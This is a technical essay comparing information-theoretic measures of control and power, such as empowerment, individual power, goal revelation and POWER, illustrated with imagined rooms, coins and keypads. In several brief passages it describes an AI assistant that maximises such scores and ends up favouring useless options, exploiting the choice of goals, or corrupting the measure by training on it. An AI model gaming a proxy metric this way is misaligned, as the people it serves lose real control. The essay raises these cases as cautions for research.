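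The gain also excludes the die's randomness. If the person normally presses switches at random, the gain is 2 bits in the switch room and 4 − 4 = 0 bits in the dice room. But H(Y) describes the outcome under her normal behaviour, so the gain depends on her habits. If she always presses switch 3, the gain in the switch room is zero because there is no uncertainty to remove. If she normally presses at random, a protocol that always presses switch 3 has a gain of the full 2 bits, although it can produce only one outcome. The gain measures how much an intervention narrows down the outcome, not how many outcomes the agent can choose among.

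Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, prove that the gain can be negative. Suppose the person looks at the coin on the table after the toss and always leaves it heads up. The outcome is certain, so H(Y) is 0. If an intervention decides whether she turns the coin, regardless of how it fell, the coin ends heads up only half the time, so H_c is 1 bit. The gain is −1 bit, although she has complete control over the coin, because her control depends on responding to what she sees and the intervention prevents that.

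Replacing H(Y) with the entropy of the outcome when the protocol sets the action at random, without revealing which value it chose, avoids both the dependence on habits and the negative values. Simoes and colleagues prove that H_c never exceeds this entropy. They also show that H_c is an ordinary conditional entropy in the world where the protocol sets the action, so subtracting H_c from the new term gives the mutual information between action and outcome in that world. For the person who always presses switch 3, a protocol that uses all four switches equally gives 2 bits. For the coin, the result is 0, the same as for actions fixed in advance.

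In 2008, Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani defined a measure called information flow, which replaces observing with intervening throughout the formula for mutual information. Open-loop empowerment is the largest information flow from actions to outcomes that any protocol can produce. Salge and colleagues accordingly describe empowerment as the greatest possible causal flow from an agent's actions to its later observations.

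### Estimates from logged behaviour

An assistant that learns from a log of what people did and what happened next may conclude that carrying an umbrella controls the rain. A longer log won't correct this, because the estimate will only get closer to 1 bit.

If the log also records rain, the assistant can look at rainy and dry days separately. The street is always wet on rainy days and never wet on dry days, so umbrellas add no information in either case. Empowerment likewise compares actions taken from the same starting state s, which guards against confounding if s includes every common cause of the action and the outcome. A log rarely includes them all, and Simoes and colleagues warn that unobserved common causes can make mutual information a misleading measure of causal influence.

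Even a log that records the rain can leave gaps. To predict the effect of carrying an umbrella on a random day, the assistant needs

p(wet | do(umbrella)) = Σ p(w) p(wet | umbrella, w),

summed over the two kinds of weather w. But nobody in the example carries an umbrella on a dry day, so the log has no cases from which to estimate one of the two terms. A few overcautious people would be enough to fill the gap. Salge and colleagues point out that the maximum in the definition of empowerment assumes a controller that is free to act and not bound to a particular strategy. A log contains only the actions that the person's strategy produced.

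Logs can also fail to show control that exists. Suppose a gardener runs the sprinkler exactly on the days when it doesn't rain. The lawn is wet every day, so a log shows no connection between the sprinkler and the lawn. If somebody set the sprinkler without regard to the weather, the lawn would be wet every day with it on and half the time with it off. The channel from the sprinkler to the lawn has a capacity of 0.32 bits, the same as for the person at the ditch.

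An agent can avoid these errors for its own actions by sometimes choosing them at random. It usually can't randomize a person's actions, so it has to rely on assumptions about what causes what. Simoes and colleagues suggest that when the causal structure is known, estimators could use do-calculus, a set of rules for inferring the effects of interventions from observations. They leave designing such estimators to future research.

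## Randomness the agent can see, and effects it cannot foresee

A fair coin lies in a box with a lever that turns the coin over. The coin landed before the person arrived, so nothing random happens after she acts. As with the coin on the table, the capacity of the channel from her action to the coin's final side is 1 bit if the lid is open and she can look first, and 0 if the lid is closed.

Let X be the coin's initial position (0 for heads, 1 for tails) and A her action (0 for leaving the lever, 1 for pulling it). The final position is

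X′ = A XOR X,

where XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. This formula holds whether the lid is open or closed. Only her knowledge of X changes, so the line between control and chance depends on what she knows as well as on how the box works.

### Making a difference without steering

Even with the lid closed, the opposite action would always have produced the opposite result. She affects the outcome every time but can't steer it, because she can't tell which action leads to heads. Capacity measures only her ability to steer the outcome, whereas directed information also counts the effect she has without steering.

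Suppose somebody disconnects the lever. With the lid closed, the coin still ends up heads half the time whether or not she pulls. An experimenter who set the lever at random and recorded only the final side could never tell this box from one with a working lever. Setting the action at random removes confounding, but to detect a working lever, the experimenter must also record which side was up beforehand.

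In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd represent noise in general as a hidden variable that, together with the action, determines the result. In the box, the hidden variable is the coin. In the slippery room, it is the length of the slide. Someone who could foresee the slide would know exactly where each of the two switches leads, and her capacity would rise from 0.2 bits to 1 bit. Someone who could foresee the roll in the dice room would know where she would land, but all four switches would still take her there, so her capacity would stay at 0.

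This matters when programmers compute such scores in a simulator, which usually generates its random numbers from a seed, a starting value that determines them all. If a programmer tries every action with the same seed, each action has only one result. The score then describes an agent that can foresee the noise, and it is 1 bit for both the closed box and the slippery room. To score an agent that can't foresee the noise, the programmer has to use a new seed for each run.

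An agent may also know part of the state. Salge and colleagues call what it can tell about its situation its context, and they compare three versions of empowerment:

- The full-state version computes the capacity separately for each state of the world and averages the results.
- The contextual version does the same for each context.
- The context-free version averages the outcome probabilities over all states first, and then computes a single capacity.

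The context-free value is never higher than the contextual value, which is never higher than the full-state value. For the box, the context-free value is 0 bits and the full-state value is 1 bit. If the lid is frosted glass and she judges the coin correctly nine times in ten, the contextual value is 0.53 bits, the same as for the loose lamp switch. Knowing the year on the coin would not raise the value, because the year does not affect what the lever does.

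### How much control a bit of information buys

Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how much looking can help. Their theorem concerns a controller that tries to make the state of a system more predictable, and it measures success by the fall in entropy from the initial state X to the final state X′:

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A).

The left side is the reduction the controller achieves. ΔH_blind is the largest reduction anyone could achieve from any starting distribution without looking. For example, a chute that always delivers the coin heads up would remove a full bit of uncertainty from a fair coin without anyone looking at it. I(X; A) is the information that the action carries about the initial state, and it is zero for someone who acts blind. Each bit of information therefore allows at most one bit of reduction beyond the best blind result.

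The proof treats a person who looks as a collection of people who don't. Consider only the occasions on which she chose a particular action a. She does the same thing on all of them, as a blind person would, so the entropy can fall by at most ΔH_blind:

H(X′ | A = a) ≥ H(X | A = a) − ΔH_blind.

Averaging over her actions gives

H(X′ | A) ≥ H(X | A) − ΔH_blind.

Someone who doesn't know her action is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(X′) is at least H(X′ | A). It follows that

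H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X | A) + ΔH_blind,

and H(X) − H(X | A) is the mutual information I(X; A).

The proof also shows why ΔH_blind has to cover every starting distribution, because looking changes the distribution that each action works on. Suppose a person is equally likely to be at place 1 or place 2 and has to say which. If she is right, she goes to place 1. If she is wrong, a sixteen-sided die sends her to one of sixteen places. With her eyes open she is always right, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0. If she guesses blind, it rises to 2.83 bits, a reduction of −1.83. Using that figure for ΔH_blind would limit her eyes-open reduction to −0.83 bits, when it is actually 1 bit. But if she always starts at place 1, she can name it blind every time and the entropy stays at 0. The true ΔH_blind is therefore at least 0, and the theorem holds.

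The box meets the limit exactly. It is a version of Touchette and Lloyd's main example, the controlled-NOT gate, which flips one bit when another bit is 1. Leaving the coin alone or turning it over at most swaps the two sides, so ΔH_blind is 0. With the lid open, a person who wants heads pulls the lever exactly when the coin shows tails, so I(X; A) is 1 bit. The coin always ends up heads, so its entropy falls by 1 bit. If the lid is closed and she decides in advance whether to pull, both sides of the inequality are 0.

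The frosted-glass case also meets the limit, with 0.53 bits of information and a reduction of 0.53 bits, but only because the coin is fair. If the coin instead starts out heads nine times in ten, and she still pulls the lever whenever it looks like tails, her action carries 0.21 bits of information about the coin. But the coin still ends up heads nine times in ten, as it would have if she had left it alone.

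So information about the state does not guarantee control. When the person copied the coin under glass with her hands, her action carried a full bit of information about a coin she couldn't affect. In another of Touchette and Lloyd's examples, a controller tries to bring a quantity to zero by subtracting a noisy reading of it. If the noise has the same variance as the quantity, subtracting the whole reading removes the quantity but leaves the noise, so the variance doesn't change. Subtracting half the reading halves the variance and lowers the entropy by half a bit, the most the theorem allows.

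The theorem is about reaching one fixed outcome, whereas empowerment counts the outcomes that an agent can choose among. The two are connected. Suppose the person decides which side she wants before she looks in the box, and call her wish Ω. For each wish, the theorem says that the coin's final entropy is at least 1 bit minus the information her action carries about its initial position. The coin's total entropy is at most 1 bit, so

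I(Ω; X′) ≤ I(X; A | Ω).

An agent can't control more bits of a fair coin than the number of bits it has about the coin. This follows directly from Touchette and Lloyd's result, though they don't draw this conclusion themselves.

Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, describe sensing and acting as complementary parts of control. Sensing concerns the least information a controller needs about the state to meet its objective. Acting concerns the most information it can pass to the state, which is empowerment. They study acting and assume that the agent knows its initial state, so their control capacity does not account for any control the agent would lose by not knowing where it starts.

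The theorem covers a single step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for several steps "very weak". That version adds up the information between state and action at each step but leaves out what the controller remembers from earlier measurements. It therefore guarantees only that some strategy stays within the limit, and other strategies may exceed it.

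### Deterministic worlds that a person cannot predict

Ignorance can also defeat control where nothing is left to chance. Neither of the next two rooms comes from the literature.

The first has sixteen buttons and sixteen places. An electrician connected each button to a different place at random, and the wiring never changes. The capacity is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Yet a newcomer who wants to reach place 9 has a 1/16 chance of getting there on her first press, no better than in the dice room. The wiring is a hidden fact, like the coin in the closed box. If we average the outcome probabilities over all possible wirings, every button is equally likely to lead to any place, and the capacity calculated from those averages is 0.

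She can learn the wiring, unlike the roll of a die. If she can come back and try again, she finds place 9 after 8.5 presses on average, and from then on she can return to it whenever she likes. In the dice room she would need 16 presses on average, and the same number again for the next visit.

In the other room, a keypad accepts any 20-digit number, and a published formula turns it into the 20-digit number of the door that opens. Each entry opens a different door, so the capacity is log₂ 10²⁰ ≈ 66.4 bits. But like the functions that protect stored passwords, the formula is easy to calculate forwards, and nobody knows a quick way to run it backwards. To find the entry for a particular door, a person has to calculate which door each entry opens, one after another, until she finds the right one. A computer that does a billion calculations per second would take about 1,600 years on average,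 and a data centre with a million such computers would take about 14 hours.

She does have some control, because she can choose a door approximately. If any door whose number begins with 00009 will do, a million trial calculations have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing to find a suitable entry. Each further digit she wants to fix takes ten times as much work.

Chaotic systems combine missing knowledge with difficult prediction. In these systems, small differences grow exponentially. Touchette and Lloyd use the logistic map,

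xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ),

where x lies between 0 and 1. When r is 3.7825, a small error in x grows by about 50 per cent per step on average, which costs 0.59 bits of knowledge at each step. Someone who knows x to one part in a million has about 20 bits to begin with, and loses almost all of them within about 34 steps.

Suppose she can nudge x slightly at the start. In an exact simulation, each nudge leads to one value 34 steps later, and different nudges can lead to values far apart, so the capacity computed from the exact state is high. But she doesn't know x exactly, so she can't tell which value a nudge will lead to. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, their first paper on the theorem, Touchette and Lloyd write that a controller that doesn't know the position "merely acts as a perturbation". An agent that computes its empowerment from an exact simulator may seek out chaotic states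 because its actions have such large effects there.

With feedback, a controller can keep x within a small interval. By the theorem, it needs at least 0.59 bits of information per step to do this, so its measurements of x must be about one and a half times as fine as the interval. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a controller that makes small adjustments to r whenever x comes close to a target value of about 0.736. They switched it on at step 50, and it held x near the target until they switched it off at step 150, when x immediately began to wander again. The controller came close to the theoretical limit when its sensor reported only which small interval x was in, and did clearly worse when the sensor had normally distributed noise.

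### Measuring only the control that an agent can use

An agent can compute capacity from its own model, using probabilities that reflect what it knows. This correctly gives 0 for the closed box and for the first press in the room with crossed wires. It also removes most of the false credit for chaotic systems over long horizons.

Salge and colleagues note that an agent which uses a model of the world only approximates its own empowerment, and that a poor model can skew the score. If a person believes that each switch in the dice room has its own lucky place, she will calculate that she has 2 bits of control that she doesn't have. A score for a single press also leaves out what she could soon learn about the crossed wires. A longer horizon with feedback would include it, but then the search has to cover plans for learning, which makes it much larger.

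Her own model doesn't help with the keypad either. It contains the formula, which implies 66.4 bits. Probabilities can represent facts she doesn't know, but here she lacks the result of a calculation.

| Situation | Capacity with full knowledge | Capacity from her own model | Control she can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, lid open | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Coin, lid closed | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
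| Crossed wires, first press | 4 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Keypad, a million trial calculations | 66.4 bits | 66.4 bits | about 17 bits |

Another reply is to coarsen the outcomes by counting similar ones as the same. Touchette and Lloyd do this for continuous systems. They call a state perfectly controllable "to accuracy Δ" if, for every target, some action is certain to bring the system within a distance Δ of it. Coarsening keeps the capacity finite and leaves out differences too fine for anyone to aim at. On the keypad, grouping the doors by their first five digits lowers the capacity to 16.6 bits, and she can use nearly all of it with a million trial calculations.

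But the right grouping depends on her computer, and someone has to choose it. Groups that are too large hide real control. Pairing up the four places in the switch room, for example, would reduce its capacity from 2 bits to 1. Grouping also fails when she can't predict even the broad outcome. Dividing the sixteen places behind the crossed wires into two groups of eight leaves a capacity of 1 bit, but she still can't choose between the groups on her first press. In the logistic map, after enough steps, even whether x is high or low depends on details too small for her to measure.

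A third approach limits the policies that the calculation considers, perhaps to those that the person could carry out. This rules out policies that depend on seeing through a closed lid. It doesn't help with the keypad, because anyone can type a 20-digit number, but it is hard to find the one that gives her what she wants. The limit therefore has to apply to how she chooses an action based on what she wants.

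Alex Turner (TurnTrout) proposed a limit of this kind in a talk on power, by which he means the ability to achieve goals in general. He imagines a dozen soldiers about to shoot a person. Some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate the soldiers who saw it, since human brains are not secure systems. The person would therefore be powerful under a measure that assumes the best possible policy, although she has no way of finding the right twitches. Turner suggests asking instead what a learning algorithm of roughly human ability could achieve, given a goal and the person's history of observations.

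In the discussion afterwards, Ben Pace objected that he didn't know how to define which solutions a human could find. Turner suggested limiting the algorithm's data or stopping its search after a set time, but said he had no clean answer yet. The time limit can matter a lot, since on the keypad, ten times as many trial calculations add about 3.3 bits of control.

Daniel Filan also raised the difficulty that many trained systems don't take a goal as an input. A program trained to play an Atari game just plays it, and there may be no obvious way to give it a different goal and see what it does. Turner agreed that this would be a real problem for anyone implementing the measure, and described his proposal as more of a conceptual tool for now.

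## Control as the ability to attain a chosen goal

Turner's proposal takes a goal and measures how well somebody would attain it. Political theorists have defined power in a similar way. According to *power and luck* (2012), an article on Steven Lukes's website, Brian Barry took power to be a person's ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction she desires. He contrasted this with luck, where a person gets what she wants without having changed anything. Channel capacity measures how far someone can change outcomes, but not whether she can change them in the direction she desires.

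### Capability and individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, put the goal back in. They treat a goal as a set of states that a person might want to bring about, such as being at place 3. Her capability for that goal is the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it. In their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a delay also lowers it:

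- C(s, g) = 1 if the current state s already fulfils the goal g.
- C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state that doesn't fulfil g.
- C(s, g) = γ E[C(s′, g)] otherwise.

The average in the last line is over the next state s′, assuming she acts as someone pursuing g would. The discount factor γ is a little below 1, so a goal she is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of γ³. The examples below set γ to 1, which makes capability the probability of reaching the goal.

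Individual power combines her capabilities over a whole family of possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the goals and ζ (zeta) is an exponent of at least 1. If she can attain any of k goals for certain, her individual power is log₂ k bits. A robot can compute this without knowing or guessing which goal she has.

Let each place in the imaginary rooms be a separate goal. In the switch room she can attain four goals with certainty and no others, so she has 2 bits for any ζ. In the dice room she attains each of sixteen goals with probability 1/16. With ζ = 1 the sum is 16 × 1/16 = 1, which gives 0 bits. With ζ = 2 it is 16 × 1/256 = 1/16, which gives −4 bits.

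| | Empowerment | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch room | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slippery room | 0.2 | 0.26 | −2.06 |
| Dice room | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Room with a single exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ζ = 1, chance adds nothing to the score because a person ends up at only one place. If she acts the same way whatever she wants, her probabilities of reaching the different places add up to 1, so the score, which is the logarithm of that sum, is 0. The sum exceeds 1 only if she would act differently for different goals and doing so would change where she is likely to end up. This assumes that no outcome fulfils more than one goal.

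Capability also accounts for feedback, since someone pursuing a goal can respond to what happens along the way. At ζ = 1, her capability is 1 bit if she can see the coin and turn it over, and 0 bits if she is blindfolded or the coin is under glass. These values match the capacity over closed-loop options.

The two scales differ when control is partial. The loose lamp switch gives her a capability of 0.9 for light and 0.9 for dark, so her individual power at ζ = 1 is log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits, while the capacity is 0.53 bits. *A Fair Objective* proves that individual power at ζ = 1 is always at least as large as capacity when a perfectly rational person makes a single choice and every outcome is a possible goal for her.

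### Why the exponent exceeds 1

Heitzig and Potham compare a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses that have four different results between them. The first person can attain either of two goals with certainty, and the second can attain any one of four goals with probability 1/2. At ζ = 1 both sums are 2, so both people have 1 bit. They also have the same empowerment. At ζ = 2 the second sum falls to 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the person with the coin tosses has 0 bits.

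The 2026 paper derives the formula from axioms. Four of them say that:

- only the capabilities matter, not the names of the goals;
- power rises continuously with each capability;
- a goal for which two situations offer equal capability doesn't affect which of them ranks higher;
- adding an unreachable goal changes nothing.

Together, these conditions imply that individual power is an increasing function of a sum in which each capability C contributes f(C) and an unreachable goal contributes 0.

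Under the reliability axiom, moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. Suppose two goals have capabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and these change to 0.3 and 0.7. At ζ = 1 the sum stays at 1, but at ζ = 2 it rises from 0.52 to 0.58, as the axiom requires. The axiom holds in general only if f curves upwards.

Another axiom requires the ranking of situations to stay the same when a delay multiplies all capabilities by the same factor. Only powers and logarithms have this property, and logarithms and negative powers are undefined for an unreachable goal. That leaves C^ζ, with ζ greater than 1 because the curve bends upwards.

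The last axiom requires power to be additive across unrelated activities. If a person plays two independent games and her goals are pairs of results, her capabilities multiply, and so do the sums. The logarithm turns this product into addition.

*A Fair Objective* suggests ζ = 2 on grounds of symmetry. With k disjoint goals, a person who can bring about any of them has log₂ k bits. If chance picks one of the k with equal probability whatever she does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k. At ζ = 2 this is −log₂ k, so complete control and complete chance lie equally far from zero. A fixed outcome that neither she nor chance can alter scores zero. (Negative scores require that the starting state fulfils no goal. The paper's general setting places every state in some goal, which keeps the score at zero or above.)

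So the preference for reliability is a separate value judgement, and ζ = 1 already distinguishes control from chance in these rooms. With a larger exponent, the measure also penalises chance, and the penalty can outweigh control. At ζ = 2, the slippery room scores −2.06 bits and the room with a single exit scores 0. An assistant that maximised this score would move a person from a room where her choice makes some difference to one where it makes none.

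The same paper proves a bound that helps explain this. For a rational person making a single choice, with every outcome a goal, individual power is at least the maximum over her action probabilities of

I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) H(S′ | A).

At ζ = 2, one bit of environmental randomness cancels one bit of controllable influence in this expression. In the slippery room, the expression equals 0.2 − 2.32 = −2.12, just below the actual score.

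### A chain from attainment to capacity

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity. Suppose a person has one of N goals, all equally likely, and an observer who doesn't know which one watches what happens. Goal revelation is I(G; ξ), the number of bits that the sequence of states ξ gives the observer about her goal G. The paper proves that

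attainment floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ capacity.

Capacity here means the maximum of directed information over all policies.

The floor comes from a guessing strategy. The observer waits to see which goal comes true and guesses that she was pursuing it. If the goals are disjoint, this guess is right at least as often as she succeeds. A standard result called Fano's inequality then limits the observer's remaining uncertainty, which has two sources: whether the guess is right, and, if it is wrong, which of the other N − 1 goals she had. Write c for 2^I(s)/N, which at ζ = 1 is her average capability. The floor is

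log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1),

where h(c) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability c. If c is below 1/N, the floor is zero.

Goal revelation cannot exceed directed information because a person's goal affects the world only through her actions. Any difference between the two comes from variation in her actions that her goal doesn't explain, such as hesitation or experimentation. Directed information cannot exceed capacity because capacity is the maximum directed information over a set of policies that includes hers.

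The switch room shows where the gaps come from. If the family contains all sixteen places, twelve goals are out of reach and her average capability is 1/4. The values, in bits, depend on what she does when she can't reach her goal.

| If the place she wants is out of reach | Floor | Goal revelation | Directed information | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She presses switch 1 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2 |
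| She presses any switch at random | 0.26 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

In the first row none of her actions are random, so all of her influence reveals something about her goal, but she uses switch 1 far more than the others and falls short of capacity. In the second row she uses all four switches equally and reaches capacity, but most of her influence comes from random presses.

The observer can fail to identify a goal because several goals may lead to the same behaviour, as thirteen do in the first row, or because different behaviours may have indistinguishable results, as in the dice room. If a hundred goals produced only two kinds of behaviour, the observer could never learn more than 1 bit about the goal.

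The theorem guarantees a minimum amount of revelation that rises with a person's individual power, so an assistant that increases this power also raises the minimum. Two counterexamples show that more revelation does not guarantee more individual power.

### The toggle board and the rewired interface

In the first, a person has three steps and faces four rooms and a board of seven toggles. At each step she can try to enter a room, flip a toggle or wait. Each of her four possible goals is to enter a particular room. An assistant decides whether the doors or the toggles will respond to her.

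If the toggles respond, each step has eight distinguishable results, since she can flip one of seven toggles or leave the board alone. Over three steps that makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of capacity. But the doors stay shut, so her capability is zero for every goal and her actions reveal nothing about what she wants.

If the doors respond, she can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay outside. These 13 histories give a capacity of 3.70 bits. She can attain every goal, so her individual power and her goal revelation are both 2 bits. An assistant that maximises her empowerment will still choose the toggles, and their lead grows without limit as a designer adds toggles or steps.

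Nothing in this example is random. The person controls the toggles, so the capacity of 9 bits is correct. The objection is that none of her goals involves the toggles. This objection depends on which goals are included. After three steps she can leave the board in any of 64 arrangements. If the family also included each arrangement as a goal, her individual power would be 6 bits with the toggles and about 2.3 bits with the doors, so the attainment measure would also rank the toggles higher.

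In the rewired interface example, a user has two buttons, one for each of two goals. Each button achieves its goal nine times in ten, and failures look the same for both. An observer learns the user's goal whenever the device works, so revelation is 0.9 bits. Someone then swaps the wires, but the user keeps pressing the button labelled with her goal.

| | Goal revelation | Capability for each goal | Floor |
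|---|---|---|---|
| Working interface | 0.9 bits | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| Rewired interface | 0.9 bits | 0 | 0 bits |

She never gets what she wants from the rewired device, but the observer, who knows about the swap, learns just as much about her goal. Mutual information depends only on how well one can tell the results apart, not on which result belongs to which goal. For the same reason, the buttons' capacity is 0.9 bits in both cases.

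Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan with an earlier version of this point, that shuffling the key bindings of an assistive interface does not change how much information the commands carry about the results. Reddy and colleagues' remedy relies on people giving noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive.

The person's capability is zero only until she notices the swap. She can then press the other button, which returns her capability to 0.9. So capability depends on what she would do given her beliefs, while capacity, as in the crossed-wires example, measures what she could do if she knew the wiring.

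### How often the measures agree

Both counterexamples are built to make the measures disagree, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 random situations, drawn from 1,000 generated environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chooses once among eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. The outcomes are also her possible goals, and she always takes the action most likely to produce the one she wants.

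On average, a state had 0.585 bits of capacity, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. Complete revelation would have been log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Noise in the outcomes accounted for 1.69 of the missing 1.83 bits, and goals that called for the same action accounted for the rest.

For an assistant, the important comparison is how the measures rank an environment's 50 states. Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

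| | Kendall's τ | Share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity and goal revelation | 0.75 | 88% |
| Goal revelation and floor | 0.62 | 81% |
| Capacity and floor | 0.58 | 79% |

The floor is an increasing function of individual power, so the figures for the floor hold for individual power too. Capacity and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8 per cent of environments, and revelation and the floor in 41.8 per cent. Random picks would match 2 per cent of the time. When revelation and the floor disagreed, the loss was usually small, since the state with the highest floor had, on average, more revelation than about 96 per cent of the states.

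Agreement was weaker with more actions and goals. With eight goals and twelve actions, τ between revelation and the floor fell to 0.56. The simulation also leaves out the causes of both counterexamples, because every outcome is a goal and every action does what the person expects. Agreement could be much worse in an environment with many toggles that nobody cares about.

### Goals that come true anyway

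Individual power can also be positive when a person controls nothing. Suppose she is in a corridor whose only exit leads to a room that is warm, dry, quiet and well lit, and she has four possible goals, each to be somewhere with one of those properties. All four come true whatever she does. Her capability for each is 1, so her individual power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the same as in the switch room. Changing ζ doesn't change this result, because 1 raised to any power is 1.

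The sum of her capabilities exceeds 1 here because the goals overlap. Heitzig and Potham suggest choosing the goals so that every course of events fulfils exactly one of them, which would rule out this case. Their 2026 paper requires only that every state fulfil at least one goal. An appendix to *A Fair Objective* proposes making every state a goal, so that nobody has to list them. But someone walking down a corridor with three steps left and no choices to make attains her present state and the next three. The proposed formula gives her just under 2 bits if the discount factor is close to 1, and would give her more in a longer corridor.

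Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a second lower bound on goal revelation, the satisfaction floor, which allows goals to overlap. It compares success under pursuit with success by chance. Let P be the probability that a person attains the goal she is pursuing, and K the average number of goals that come true, whether she wanted them or not. If there are N equally likely goals, then q = K/N is the probability that the outcome fulfils a goal picked at random without regard to what she was pursuing. The satisfaction floor is

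P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q)).

This quantity, the relative entropy, is zero when P equals q and grows as the two become more different. The proof reduces each interaction to one yes-or-no fact, whether the goal came true. If that fact depends on which goal the agent was pursuing, the whole interaction must carry at least as much information about the goal as that fact does.

| | P | q | Satisfaction floor |
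|---|---|---|---|
| Four goals that always come true | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Switch room, four goals | 1 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Dice room, sixteen goals | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0 bits |

A high success rate can therefore be weak evidence of control. Suppose the users of a service attain their goals 80 per cent of the time, and a typical outcome fulfils five out of ten possible goals. A goal picked at random would then be fulfilled half the time, so the satisfaction floor is only 0.28 bits.

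The satisfaction floor measures how far success departs from chance in either direction, so it is also positive when pursuing a goal makes that goal less likely. The rewired interface, with P = 0 and q = 0.45, scores 0.86 bits, while the working interface scores only 0.65. Using the floor to measure control therefore also requires checking that P is greater than q, which restores the part of Barry's definition about the direction a person desires.

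Unlike individual power, P and q concern only what people did, so one can estimate them from logs of which goal each person was pursuing and which goals came true. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using such estimates to monitor how much power the users of a deployed AI system keep. They advise against training a system to raise the measured power, because using the measurement as a reward corrupts it.

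### Which goals, and which person

Even when no goals overlap, the score depends on how finely someone divides them. In the switch room, the goal of being at place 3 could be split into four, one for each compass direction she might face there. If she can turn freely, she then has seven attainable goals instead of four, and her individual power rises from 2 bits to 2.81. *A Fair Objective* acknowledges that such choices can distort the measure and that somebody could exploit them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximising individual power could itself exploit the choice of goals.

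The keypad with 20-digit numbers is a more extreme case. Suppose a person has time for a million trial calculations. If each door is a separate goal, her chance of finding the entry for the one she wants is about 1 in 10¹⁴. There are 10²⁰ doors, so her individual power is 19.9 bits at ζ = 1 and −26.6 bits at ζ = 2. If the same person at the same keypad has goals that specify only the first five digits of the door, she nearly always succeeds, and her power is 16.6 bits at either value of ζ.

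This calculation had to assume how she would search. Measuring capability always requires such a model, because capability concerns how a person would pursue goals she may never have. An advantage of including the model is that confusing her lowers the score. In the switch room, a person who presses the right switch 95 per cent of the time has an individual power of 1.93 bits at ζ = 1. If she becomes so confused that she presses switches without regard to her goal, her individual power falls to 0, although her empowerment stays at 2 bits.

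In this model, adding options can also reduce a person's individual power. Suppose each option leads to a different goal, and she is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one. At ζ = 2, her individual power peaks at 2.40 bits with 19 options and falls to 1.51 bits with 100, because she so often picks the wrong one. Her empowerment keeps rising and reaches 6.64 bits with 100 options. At ζ = 1, her individual power never falls as options are added, so the preference for fewer options depends on the exponent ζ as well as on her mistakes.

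A wrong model gives a wrong score. In the 2025 paper, the robot assumes that a person expects it to take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage the robot to make commitments, not because it is realistic. In their later paper, they warn that training might produce convenient but inaccurate models, leading to "wishful thinking" about what people can achieve. The chain of inequalities doesn't correct for a wrong model, because a lower bound computed from a model applies only to the person as modeled.

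### Average reward instead of a list of goals

Turner and colleagues use reward functions instead of sets of states, so that a person can care about some outcomes more than others. Their measure, which they write as POWER, is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V*(s) − R(s)].

The average is over reward functions R, drawn from a distribution that somebody has to choose. V*(s) is the expected total reward, discounted by γ, of an agent that starts in s and pursues R perfectly. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the present state, because the agent gets it whatever it does. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

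Suppose each place has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a person stays wherever she lands. In the switch room she picks the best of four places, so POWER is the expected maximum of four draws, 0.8. POWER is 0.53 in the slippery room and 0.5 in both the dice room and the room with a single exit. The die adds nothing to POWER, because she has to choose a switch before it falls and the calculation averages over the places where it might send her. If the formula used the best of the sixteen places instead, POWER in the dice room would be about 0.94.

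POWER is closely related to capability. In these rooms it equals her average capability if each reward function gives 1 to a single place, with every place equally likely, and 0 to the rest. With graded rewards, POWER is also higher when outcomes are more reliable, without needing an exponent. A choice between two certain outcomes has a POWER of 0.67, while a choice between two coin tosses with four different results has 0.62, because each toss averages a good reward with a worse one.

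An agent can still have high POWER through luck if the reward distribution favours places it would reach anyway. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution which rewards only one terminal state gives that state the highest possible POWER, although an agent there can do nothing more. This is the same problem as the four goals that always come true. Subtracting the reward of the best policy that ignores which reward function applies could correct for it. This would leave 0.3 in the switch room and 0 in both the dice room and the terminal state.

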